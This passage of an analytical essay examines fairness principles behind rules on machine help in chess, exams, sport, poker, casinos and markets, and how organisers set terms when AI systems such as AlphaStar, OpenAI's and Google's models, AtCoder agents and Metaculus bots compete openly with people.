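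Kramnik announced within a week that he had appealed and alleged repeated procedural violations, as Алешин (2026) reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*. He then took the case to CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). CAS panels often take weeks or months to rule after a hearing. In September Kramnik also said he had sued FIDE for about $675,000 in damages in Lausanne, where it is headquartered.

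## Which principles of fairness explain the rules

In its case against Kramnik, FIDE took for granted that a player who consults an engine during a game has cheated. A trader does nothing wrong by letting a program choose the price and timing of orders, although the program does much the same kind of work as the engine. The table shows what else differs between the six settings.

| Setting | Opponent | Purpose | Forbidden help | Form of rule | Proof required | Who writes the rule |
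|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in England | None directly, though candidates later compete for places | Measure knowledge or skill | Anything that does part of the construct | Ban in the exam room, limits on AI in coursework | For a phone, possession; for AI, the board weighs the evidence | JCQ and the exam boards, regulated by Ofqual |
| Chess | Another player | Find the better player | Engines, notes and outside advice | Ban | For cheating, "comfortable satisfaction"; for a phone, possession | FIDE |
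| Sports | Other athletes | Compare human performance | Equipment that does too much of the work | Caps and bans | Usually the equipment itself; for Pistorius's blades, a net advantage more likely than not | Each sport's federation or league |
| Online poker | Other players | Test skill for money, with a fee for the site | Bots and live advice | Ban during play | Whatever satisfies the site | The site, under its licence |
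| Nevada casinos | The casino | Sell bets at a margin | Devices that give an advantage | Criminal ban | Use, or possession with intent, beyond reasonable doubt | The state legislature |
| Markets | Whoever takes the other side of the trade | Set prices and raise capital | Misleading or disorderly conduct, by people or programs | Admission with rules of conduct | For spoofing, intent to cancel the order | Legislatures, regulators and exchanges |

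The standard of proof mostly depends on how severe the penalty is. Nevada can send a device user to prison, so it has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. An exam board that takes away marks only has to find that the candidate had a phone.

No single principle of fairness explains every row. Six come up repeatedly in disputes about machine help:

- The skill being tested must stay the competitor's own.
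- Help is fair if every competitor can obtain it.
- Competitors should have the same information.
- Competitors must keep to published rules that they agreed to.
- A rule may protect the organiser, or people outside the contest.
- Officials must be able to enforce the rule.

### Obstacles that players choose

In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that the rules of a game forbid the most efficient means of reaching its goal, and that players accept them just because there would otherwise be no game. A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but may not carry it there. Suits described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

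He illustrated it with a traveller, Smith, who wants to get from A to C for a concert and learns that he may not take the direct route through B. Smith asks whether there are dragons at B, but the only obstacle is a rule. Another traveller, Jones, supports the rule because he is in a race to reach C without going through B.

Chess players are in Jones's position. An engine would get them to checkmate more reliably, but they want to get there without one. For Suits, someone who breaks a rule of this kind has not won at all, because he was not playing the game. An investor is more like Smith. She wants a return on her savings and has no interest in earning it without a computer. A regulator who wants to restrict her program has to identify a harm equivalent to the dragon, such as prices that mislead other people.

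Few exam candidates enjoy working without a phone for its own sake, so an exam board can't defend its phone ban as part of the game. But the ban does serve a purpose outside the exam, because the certificate is useful only if universities and employers can believe it.

Suits compared the inventor of a game to someone drawing a line between permitted and forbidden means. If the line is too loose, the game becomes too easy or stops working, and if it is too tight, nobody can play. Many lines would work, so golf can allow a weather forecast and forbid a wind gauge without contradiction. For the same reason, his theory can't show that chess has to forbid engines. Chess in which both players consulted an engine would meet his definition of a game, provided the rules forbade some other helpful means.

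He treated rules with a fixed penalty separately, because a player may sensibly break one when the gain outweighs the penalty, as hockey players sometimes do. In practice, golfers can't sensibly do this with the rule on devices, even though the penalty for a first breach is a fixed two strokes. One forbidden reading could hardly ever save a golfer two strokes, and a second breach means disqualification.

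### Whose skill decides the result

A rule-maker needs some idea of what a contest should show before choosing which help to forbid. Robert Simon's *Fair Play* presents athletic competition as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence", according to the book description published by Hamilton College, where he was a professor. On this view, opponents benefit each other by being hard to beat. A chess player who secretly uses an engine denies his opponent that benefit even if he loses, because she came to test herself against a person.

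That explains why players mind so much, but not how much of a performance has to come from the player. The sports philosopher Sigmund Loland compared two answers in *The Ethics of Performance-Enhancing Technology in Sport* (2009). On what he calls the narrow theory, sport exists to push human performance as far as it will go. Competitors need equal equipment during the contest because the result would otherwise be a bad measurement, but they may prepare however they like, including with drugs. On the wide theory, which he prefers, sport should also develop athletes as free and responsible people, so they need to understand and control their own performance.

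For this reason Loland is wary of what he calls "expert-administrated" technologies, which improve performance without really requiring effort or control from the athlete. Drugs are the main example, but he notes that supporters of the wide theory are sceptical even of harmless technologies, such as tents that imitate the thin air of high altitude.

Both theories are consistent with letting chess and poker players prepare with software, since the players still have to apply what they learned by themselves. The theories differ on live advice. Two players who use the same engine during a game are equally equipped, so the narrow theory's argument about measurement gives little reason to forbid it. The wide theory gives a better reason, since the players would no longer be responsible for the moves.

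Running shoes are a harder case for the wide theory. Experts design the foam, and it saves a runner energy without any extra effort from her. Loland accepts new equipment if it is harmless and available to everyone, but on grounds of effort alone it is hard to see why the foam is more acceptable than the tent. Perhaps the difference is that she controls the shoe with every step, but control is a matter of degree. Loland does not think unclear cases are a serious problem for the theory, because they give people in sport a reason to keep arguing about where the line should be. World Athletics, however, has to draw a line, and its 40 mm limit is one that inspectors can measure.

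The principle that the tested skill must be the competitor's own explains the ban on chess engines, the ban on asking a phone which golf club to use, and most exam rules, including the rule that a reading pen may read a word aloud but not define it. It does not explain why poker sites ban software that finds a seat beside weak opponents, since that software does not help the player play the hand. It also does not explain the rules in blackjack, where the casino never agreed to a quest for excellence and would prefer that customers not play well.

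### When everyone has the machine

Strong chess engines are free, anyone with a phone can run one, and FIDE could provide the same engine to every player. Unequal access therefore cannot explain why FIDE bans engines.

Equal access to equipment can preserve the order in which competitors would finish without it. Suppose two swimmers would finish in 50.0 and 50.5 seconds in ordinary suits, and a fast suit takes 2% off either time. If only the slower swimmer wears one, she finishes in 49.49 seconds and wins. If both wear one, they finish in 49.0 and 49.49 seconds, and the faster swimmer wins.

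If a grandmaster and a club player both copy their moves from the same engine, they will play about equally well. The result will no longer depend on who is better at chess, which the contest was supposed to reveal. Equal access preserves the ranking by skill when a machine adds a similar amount to each competitor's performance, but not when it does the work for them.

Even in the swimmers' case, equal access has a cost, since both have paid for suits and neither has gained a place. The philosopher Joseph Heath describes the same pattern in ordinary training in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007). If everyone trains three hours a day, a less talented runner has a reason to train for four. The others then follow, and the most talented runner still wins, but everyone has given up more of the day. Each runner would be better off if they all trained less, but any runner who cut back alone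 would risk falling behind.

Equal access is more useful for setting terms once a rule-maker has decided to allow some help. World Athletics requires shoe companies to offer a new model for sale before athletes race in it, the College Board puts a graphing calculator in its test software, and exchanges give trading firms cables of equal length. Competitors with the same access to a shoe or a cable may still benefit from it by different amounts.

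Disabled candidates are a clear exception to the idea that everyone should have the same tools, because an exam board sometimes cannot measure the same skill in everyone if they all use identical equipment.

### Visible cards and public news

Hardly anyone would defend a poker player who can see the other players' cards. The principle of equal information explains that judgement very well, and it helps to explain why PokerStars stopped players from buying records of hands they had never played.

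Equal access to information does not explain Nevada's device law, because a blackjack computer uses only the cards that everyone at the table has seen. Chess is an even clearer case, because both players can see the whole position throughout the game. An engine adds calculation but no new facts. The news in latency arbitrage is also public, and the winner acts on it sooner.

The principle of equal information could not separate the phone from the mental count even if its defenders counted the result of a calculation as information. "Play the queen to h5" would then be information that only one player has, but so would a grandmaster's own analysis or the running total in a card counter's head. The principle would therefore forbid people to out-think their opponents.

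Markets often reward people for knowing more than others. Suppose a fund spends $1 million on research and discovers that a company is in trouble. If it had to share the discovery before trading, it would have little reason to pay for the research, and the shares would stay overpriced. Heath compares a market to an infrared camera because it makes hidden preferences visible as prices, but someone first has to trade on what they want or know.

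The principle is more persuasive when applied to casinos, since customers can't tell why a dealer is shuffling. Nevada's delay on MindPlay's count makes sense as an attempt to stop the house from using information it alone had collected.

### Agreeing to the rules, and being able to leave

Suits thought that the players of a game must knowingly accept its rules in order to play it. This consent explains why it is wrong to break even a fairly arbitrary rule, because the opponent has given up the same advantage and expects the other player to do so too. Consent also explains the British rule on poker bots, since customers who know that they may face a bot can decide whether to play.

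Consent is easiest to apply as a principle when the rule is clear. In 2024 the WSOP's written rule covered help only during a hand, so it was hard to accuse Tamayo of breaking an agreement by talking to his friends between hands. But the law does not always depend on a published rule. When the UK Supreme Court found that Ivey had cheated by asking for cards to be turned round, it relied on the nature of the game as well as its rules.

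Players also don't consent to everything they expect. In an example Heath borrows from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, a buyer expects a used-car dealer to lie about a car's faults, but that expectation does not give the dealer permission to lie. Likewise, someone who assumes that a few opponents on a poker site are getting live advice has not agreed to it by logging in.

Consent means less when people have no good alternative to taking part. Waheed Hussain, in *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), distinguishes ordinary games from institutions that control access to important goods and that people can't easily leave. He argues that competition in these institutions can be morally defective even when it is fair.

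Hussain's main example is a physics department with two junior academics, each with a 50% chance of a permanent job. The department could give a job to each one who meets a standard, regardless of how the other does, or give a single job to whichever of them makes the more important contribution. Hussain thinks the second scheme is no less fair, because the chances are the same and the department judges both people on relevant work. But under the second scheme, every paper one of them publishes pushes the other closer to losing a career. Each has a powerful reason to disregard the other's hopes, and he regards this as a defect even if the two remain friends.

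A sixteen-year-old can't reasonably refuse to take GCSEs as she could refuse a game of tennis, so her agreement to the rules does little to justify them. The exam board needs a better justification, such as the need for accurate results, and owes her a fair hearing if it accuses her of cheating. A poker player who dislikes GGPoker's software ban can close the account, though this is harder for someone who plays for a living.

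Hussain's distinction also helps identify the victims of cheating. If a university admits everyone who reaches a certain grade, a candidate who cheats misleads the university but takes nobody's place. If it admits only the best 100, the cheat displaces the honest candidate who would have come 100th. Hussain favours admitting everyone who reaches a set standard, or lowering the stakes where competition remains. He points to California's 1960 plan for higher education, under which students competed for places at the more selective public universities, but community colleges were open to any adult who could benefit.

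Lower stakes would give candidates less reason to smuggle in a phone, but some would still be tempted, because a fixed standard leaves some people just below it. Governments would also have to pay for everyone who qualified, and Hussain reports that California has abandoned core parts of its plan.

### Benefits to people outside the contest

Two petrol stations on opposite corners would both make more money if neither cut its prices. Heath uses such a case to show why the golden rule fits competition badly. We don't want either owner to hold back out of kindness to the other. The competition is hard on both stations, but drivers pay less, and people can tell from prices how scarce things are.

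Heath considers a competition healthy when its benefits to other people outweigh what the competitors lose. The rules should permit methods that produce those benefits and forbid those that do not. A skater may practise to beat her rival but may not have the rival's knee struck, as associates of the American skater Tonya Harding arranged in 1994. Competitors' intentions matter less, since the skater wants to win in either case.

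This principle explains the row on markets better than any other. If a program makes trading cheaper or prices more accurate, savers and companies benefit. Spoofing puts a false signal into the price, so the law forbids it for both people and programs. The speed race also fits the theory. Firms keep spending to stay level, like the runners who train ever longer, but almost nobody else benefits.

Heath's argument also applies to the trading programs that learned not to compete with one another. When sellers keep a price artificially high, with or without an agreement, other people conclude that the good is scarcer than it is and move resources towards it.

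Heath thinks that much of the benefit in sport goes to spectators, who see athletes push back the limits of human achievement. This explanation is incomplete for chess. A player with a hidden engine produces better moves, so spectators who only wanted good moves would benefit from his cheating. Those spectators can already watch engine championships. People follow human chess to see what humans can do, so Simon's question of whose excellence is on display matters here too.

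A theory based on outside benefits also does not easily account for individual rights. A review of a later collection of Heath's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he bases his rules on market efficiency and not on rights or fairness. This is a serious limitation outside markets, since a disabled candidate is entitled to a reasonable adjustment even if nobody else gains from it. Similarly, the Court of Arbitration for Sport did not consider whether spectators would enjoy watching Pistorius.

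Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, disagrees with Heath more fundamentally. He argues that Heath has not shown that competition has a separate morality, and that ordinary moral norms can accommodate competitive acts. The two views probably lead to the same verdict on hidden machine help, because ordinary morality already condemns people who promise to play unaided and then consult an engine.

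The case for protecting the organiser is different and is strongest in casinos. Suits suggested that games of pure chance offer players hope and fear in place of skill, though he was unsure whether roulette was one of them. A customer with a roulette computer has much less to fear, but if many customers carried one, the game might not survive for everyone else. The device law therefore protects the casino and, indirectly, its customers.

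### What officials can check

A rule's wording often depends more on what officials can enforce than on the rule's aim. Exam boards banned all watches so that invigilators wouldn't have to pick out the smartwatches. PokerStars allowed a basic chart during play partly because it couldn't stop anyone from printing one. Neither decision was based on a view that ordinary watches are unfair or that charts are harmless.

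Still, rule-makers keep some bans that are hard to enforce. FIDE bans signals from an accomplice in the audience, even though an arbiter may never notice them. Heath gives an example from sport in which officials did leave a gap. Some healthy athletes used asthma drugs to improve their breathing before a contest, and officials had no real way to tell them from athletes who needed the medicine. Heath argues that the healthy athletes still acted wrongly, because officials had not meant to permit this use.

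A rule-maker who leaves such a gap should therefore say whether the help is allowed, as PokerStars did by specifying which charts players could use. Otherwise, conscientious players may avoid the help while less scrupulous ones use it.

The best reason to care about enforcement is that cheating harms honest players. Chess is zero-sum, so whatever a cheat gains from an engine's move, an honest opponent loses. Heath observes that competitors come under pressure to cheat once others do, whereas surgeons, for example, don't face the same kind of pressure when a colleague performs unnecessary operations. He thinks this pressure may sometimes excuse a competitor who gives in, but that it never makes the cheating right.

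### Whether the rules mainly protect incumbents

A sceptic could say that the real purpose of rules on machine help is not fairness but protecting organisers' income and the position of people who are already winning. Loland describes a related view of sport, which he calls relativist, that sporting values matter only so far as they bring prestige or profit. He thinks this view offers insight into the politics of elite sport but doesn't help anyone decide which technology should be acceptable.

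The sceptic has plenty of evidence. Nevada's legislature passed its device law within weeks, for an industry that was losing money to hidden computers. GGPoker forbids outside displays of opponents' statistics and supplies its own. The WSOP restricted phones during a hand but made an exception for the betting app of the company that hosts the event. The last two cases are especially strong evidence because the organiser's own product is exempt from a restriction that supposedly protects the players.

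Competitors can be just as protective. Heath recalls the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British university runners tacitly agree that nobody should train too hard. They pressure an outsider who does, and he wins anyway. Loland adds that amateur rules once reserved sport for the higher social classes. A grandmaster who spent thirty years learning to calculate also has an obvious interest in keeping engines out of tournaments.

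But the runner beat his rivals through his own work, and they objected to how much effort he made, while chess players object that someone with an engine has made too little. A ban on training would protect talented people from having to work, whereas a ban on engines still lets a newcomer study with the best engine in the world and then beat the grandmaster.

Commercial interests do not always favour incumbents either. The Wheeler Centre, a literary institute in Melbourne, attributes the end of Olympic amateur rules after the 1988 Games partly to television, since viewers and advertisers wanted more skill and competition. It also points to Soviet athletes, who trained full time while officially being students or soldiers. The pursuit of revenue therefore helped to remove a rule that had kept people out.

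Powerful companies also lose some of these disputes. FINA banned swimsuits that manufacturers had spent money developing, and Citadel Securities failed to stop IEX's delay. Nevada's courts protected people who counted cards in their heads, and New Jersey's casinos still can't bar them. The sceptical view that the rules protect incumbents does not explain these outcomes well unless its defenders call every winner the real incumbent, and then no evidence could count against it.

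A self-interested motive also does not make a rule bad, as poker sites' bans on bots show. Two more useful tests are whether the rule goes further than its stated purpose requires and whether the organiser follows it too. The device law does badly on the first test because of its prison terms, and GGPoker's display does badly on the second.

Heath would add a duty not to lobby against rules that correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they opposed compulsory seat belts. The Business Ethics Blog similarly argued that large phone companies that wanted to keep Verizon out of their market could try to outdo a rival but had no ethical right to limit competition. Exchanges would break this duty if they opposed batch auctions only to keep selling fast connections, but not if they opposed them because of the evidence from Taiwan.

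## Terms for AI systems that compete openly with people

An AI system that enters a contest under its own name deceives nobody about who is playing. The organiser still has to set terms for it, because its result means little unless people know what it was allowed to use.

| Term | What the organiser has to decide |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may enter a system, and how many systems each owner may enter |
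| Time | Whether the machine must stop when people eat and sleep |
| Computing power | Whether to cap the hardware or its cost, and whether training counts |
| Internet access | Whether the system may search for answers or call other programs |
| Human help | Whether its makers may restart it, adjust it or choose among its answers |
| Attempts | Whether to count only submissions, or also answers the system discards in private |
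| Scoring | Who marks the work, and by what measure |
| Prizes | Whether a machine can take a place or money from a person |
| Publicity | Who announces the result, and whether failures come out too |

Organisers can easily overlook how results are publicised. Suppose ten companies quietly enter the same contest, and each has a one-in-five chance of an impressive score. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and if those that fail say nothing, the public hears only about successes. An organiser can prevent this by making companies declare their entry beforehand.

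### Chess with engines allowed

The simplest arrangement is to give machines their own event. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), programs play one another on hardware that the organiser supplies. Even there, equal hardware is hard to define, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors while Leela Chess Zero needs graphics chips. The best engines would draw most games from the normal starting position, so the organisers choose openings that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice with colours reversed. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one wins the two-game match 1½ to ½.

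Correspondence chess is a separate event for people who use engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's rules (ICCF, 2026) require players to decide their own moves but let them consult engines, databases and books first. Players may not consult other people, except teammates in a team event. FIDE bans all of these sources during a game, whereas ICCF requires every rated event to allow computers.

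A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* asked why correspondence chess doesn't just ban engines. ICCF could hardly enforce a ban, because players think at home and the standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves.

Allowing engines in correspondence chess has solved the problem of cheating with them, but top players now almost never beat one another. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games in the 33rd world championship final, played from November 2022 to August 2025, were draws. The other ten were wins by default after the former world champion A. S. Dronov died. The ten opponents who received those wins shared the title, and the six who had drawn with him did not share it. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with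 twelve more wins than losses.

ICCF has since changed its rules so that an adjudicator normally decides a dead player's unfinished games. It also lets organisers break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves. During an agreed stretch of the game, each player sends a move together with an answer to the reply they expect, and scores a point if the opponent plays that reply. This separates players with equal scores, but it rewards a different skill from winning at chess, and two people with the same engine may both find it easy to predict each other's moves. A contributor to Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws*, an online discussion, described another experiment, a tournament with set openings, as in TCEC. That seems more promising, because players would still have to win games.

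### Marking a machine alongside people

An organiser can also give a machine the same questions as human contestants and mark its answers without ranking it among them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems. Dawn reported that the olympiad's president confirmed its score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Five students had full marks. OpenAI announced the same score for its model, but had former medallists mark the answers.

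A year later, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, scored 100%, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported. Xiaohongshu stressed that no earlier language model had achieved a perfect score under the olympiad's official judging. Official judging matters because contestants write proofs, and a marker has to decide how much an incomplete one is worth.

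Marking is less of a problem in programming, where a computer can test the answers. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's system had the same problem file and the same five hours as the students, and it sent its answers to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Willison (2025) established that the system could run code but had no internet access. Google's system worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students.

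Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its system solved ten ICPC problems in a combined 677 minutes and would have come second among the university teams. The total exceeds the contest's five hours because the ICPC adds up the time from the start of the contest to each solution.

The students and the AI systems had the same problems and time limit, but not the same limits on who or what could work on the answers. An ICPC team is three students sharing one computer. OpenAI used two models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one and chose which answers to submit. A team receives a 20-minute penalty for submitting a wrong answer to a problem it later solves, but a system can privately write and discard any number of answers without a penalty. Students can discard ideas too, but they can't try nearly as many in five hours.

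VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* (2025) noted that the models technically didn't compete alongside the teams. This arrangement protects the students' places and medals. It works because one contestant's answers do not affect anyone else's. A poker program such as Pluribus, by contrast, has to play in the same game as its competitors because poker requires opponents.

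### AlphaStar's view and speed

In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, opposing players build armies and fight in real time on a map much larger than the screen. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind revealed that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, in private matches.

AlphaStar could see every uncovered part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move the camera to look at one area at a time. DeepMind had limited its speed, and it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Players objected that the average was misleading because people make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar could save its actions for a battle and then direct many units at once with great precision.

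DeepMind prepared another version that had to move the camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes the change as an effort to remove one source of unfairness. A single game can't show how much the camera mattered, since MaNa had also had time to learn from his earlier defeats.

Later that year DeepMind kept the camera and limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting repeats. This addressed the objection about bursts much better than a limit on the average rate could. The new version played anonymously online against people who had agreed they might face it, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

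Canaan and colleagues also cite the commentator Haomiao Huang, who argued that the original AlphaStar was right to exploit its precision because the research was meant to help with real problems. Someone who wants the best controller for a factory has no reason to slow it down. But a handicap is useful for testing whether a machine plans better than a person, because wins that come from faster actions are poor evidence of better planning.

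OpenAI's program for the team game *Dota 2* drew similar objections. It could read the exact health of every visible unit, while a person has to click on units one at a time to see it. The program waited 200 milliseconds before reacting, about as long as a person takes, but still coordinated its attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. A critic pointed out that tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

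In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public over four days. But one human team won ten games in a row against it. Play against many different opponents can expose a weakness that a short match against champions does not reveal.

### What a level field would require

Canaan and colleagues consider a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They distinguish seven ways people and machines may be unequal.

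| Dimension | What the two sides would need to share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | AlphaStar's view of the whole map |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | A person needs a mouse and keyboard |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | Programs can play themselves far more often than a person could play |
| Knowledge | The same reference material | Deep Blue had a database of openings |
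| Compute | The same computing power | Nobody knows how to compare a brain with a data centre |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the world | A person guesses that fire in a new game is dangerous |

Contests between people mostly equalise input and output, for example by banning some drugs or separating competitors by weight. Differences in the other dimensions count as part of a player's skill. Spectators admire a grandmaster who remembers more openings than her rival, but may call the same advantage unfair in a program.

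An organiser could try to compensate by giving the person the program's tools. Deep Blue used tables for openings and endgames, so a human opponent might reasonably ask for the same tables. It also tried out sequences of moves before choosing one, so the person might ask for spare boards to do the same. Canaan and colleagues extend this reasoning to an absurd case, in which one algorithm chooses the moves for both sides. Correspondence chess has come fairly close to such a match.

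They conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a human being, with a human history. That seems right, but an organiser doesn't need complete fairness. Human contestants also differ in training, money and sleep. The organiser only needs to equalise the differences that would spoil the particular test, and publish the rest. In a board game, for example, nobody would learn much more by making the program move the pieces with a robotic arm.

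### Two years of finals at AtCoder

The Japanese site AtCoder lets AI systems compete openly against people in its world finals. The finals have an algorithm division, whose problems have exact answers, and a heuristic division, in which contestants keep improving a program for an open-ended task.

In 2025 OpenAI's model entered the heuristic final and led for most of the ten hours. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%. He was "completely exhausted", according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that everyone used identical hardware, presumably meaning the machines for running and testing programs, since running OpenAI's model would have required much more.

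For 2026, AtCoder announced a "Human vs. AI" exhibition match in both divisions. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the first-place winner would receive a million yen, plus the 600,000-yen Humanity Prevails Award for also beating OpenAI's agent. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which prevented a fast program from overloading the judging system. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. People need those hours for sleep, but a program could use them to search for a better answer, so the break treats both equally only if the program must stop too.

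The organisers chose a heuristic problem they expected to suit people, but OpenAI's system won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The next day, the system solved all five algorithm problems in seven hours, while none of the 12 human finalists solved the hardest two. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) shows that a perfect score was 8,300 points. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

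The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system had no internet access but used additional software to apply more computing power to the problems. OpenAI also sponsored the event. A sponsor gains publicity if its product wins, so the organiser needs to keep control of the problems and the marking. AtCoder's heuristic contest at least based its final ranking on fresh test data that contestants could not see while they worked.

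### Forbidden to entrants, open to a declared machine

AtCoder bars people in its regular algorithm contests from using most AI help, under rules based on what AI could do in October 2025 (AtCoder, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, 2025). Contestants must turn off AI code completion and may not use AI to translate a program into another programming language. They normally may not read AI summaries in search results. Seeing one by accident is not automatically a violation, but AtCoder may suspend an account for deliberately using one.

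These bans are consistent with the exhibition match. A ranking of people is useful only if people did the work, and entering a machine openly does not mislead anyone about that. The rival site Codeforces set a slightly different rule in 2024. Its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, allowed contestants to use AI to translate a problem's text and to complete minor pieces of code, but not to summarise or interpret the text.

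AtCoder began with looser rules for heuristic contests. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, it welcomed AI as a support for human creativity but objected to programs that generate large numbers of answers and select among them, because in a short contest they could make computing power matter more than the person. Entrants could ask AI for ideas or code, but could not run it in an automatic loop of testing and improvement.

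AI products soon made this rule difficult to follow. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* explained that some chat services had started running such loops on their own in response to an ordinary request, so an entrant could break the rule without meaning to. AtCoder decided to prohibit generative AI in short heuristic contests, except for code completion. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* added that recent systems could perform at a high level in much of what the contests required.

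For longer contests, AtCoder has considered separate "human only" and "with AI" divisions. Its survey *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* asked contestants whether they wanted these divisions and where to draw the boundary. Two divisions would let people learn to direct AI without forcing everyone to do so. The human-only division would still depend on entrants' honesty when they work at home, and the AI division could become a contest over who can pay for the most computing.

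### Equal time or equal cost

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, won one of AtCoder's short heuristic contests with an agent that beat 804 people. The computing cost $1,300. The organiser compared what everyone achieved in the same time, as contests normally do, but an employer deciding whom to hire might compare what each could achieve for the same money.

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 points in a four-hour contest and uses $1,300 of computing. A skilled programmer who charges $100 an hour scores 900 in the same four hours. If she kept working, she would reach 1,010 after 13 hours, when her bill would also be $1,300.

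| Comparison | Agent | Programmer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours each | 1,000 | 900 | Agent |
| $1,300 each | 1,000 | 1,010 | Programmer |

If the price of computing halves, the agent's result costs $650, which pays for only six and a half hours of the programmer's time. She might score 940 points in that time, and the agent would win both comparisons although neither it nor the programmer had improved. A comparison by cost therefore needs to give the date of its prices. Whoever makes the comparison also has to decide whether to include the cost of training the model, and perhaps the years the programmer spent learning.

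After the 2026 heuristic final, Psyho told Understanding AI that, as a rough guess, people would have needed several more days, if not longer, to catch up with OpenAI's system. Giving both sides equal time clearly favoured the machine, but whether equal budgets would have done so depends on how much OpenAI spent on computing.

### Bots and professional forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus has compared people with bots since 2024, and its results also depend on the measure. Both sides estimate the chances of future events, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a given date. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus also gave ten professional forecasters 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

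Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. It chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, which avoided picking bots that had just been lucky on the questions both sides answered. In an earlier round, according to Metaculus, the professionals had two days for each question and could see one another's forecasts.

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens after the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(50/60), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026) published the average scores for six seasons in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

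| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But the result does not prove that they were equal either, because a modest difference could have gone undetected.

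The professionals did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot. In summer only four did, although professionals still took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts helped the bots up to a point. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals, worse than the team of ten bots, but a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

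The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If the professionals won 63 questions by ten points each and the bots won the other 36 by about 14 points each, the average gap would be only 1.25 points. The average is more useful than the count of wins to a forecaster who wants to avoid rare, serious mistakes.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about the best systems using a separate test. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares these systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

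Bots may also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for people. In spring 2026, one bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but many of the people it beat had hardly taken part. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

Stronger bots did much better that summer. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that one was leading the Cup on 20 August and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that enters such bots, but the public leaderboard supports his account. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September.

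Unlike trading bots on prediction markets, bots in the Cup can't win prizes, so they don't take money from the people they beat. Metaculus runs a separate $50,000 tournament for bots and requires their makers to complete a survey about how the bots work before it pays them (Metaculus, 2026). It also gives entrants free use of models, with support from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The contest therefore depends less on who can afford the computing, although the companies whose models are competing help to pay for it.

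## Software that competes with people for tickets, purchases and bets

People who try to buy a concert ticket or bid for a used camera online have not agreed to play a game, and they may not know that they are competing with software. A ticket sale isn't meant to find the most skilful buyer, so the remedies against such software protect things other than a test of skill.

| Setting | Remedy | What it mainly protects |
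|---|---|---|
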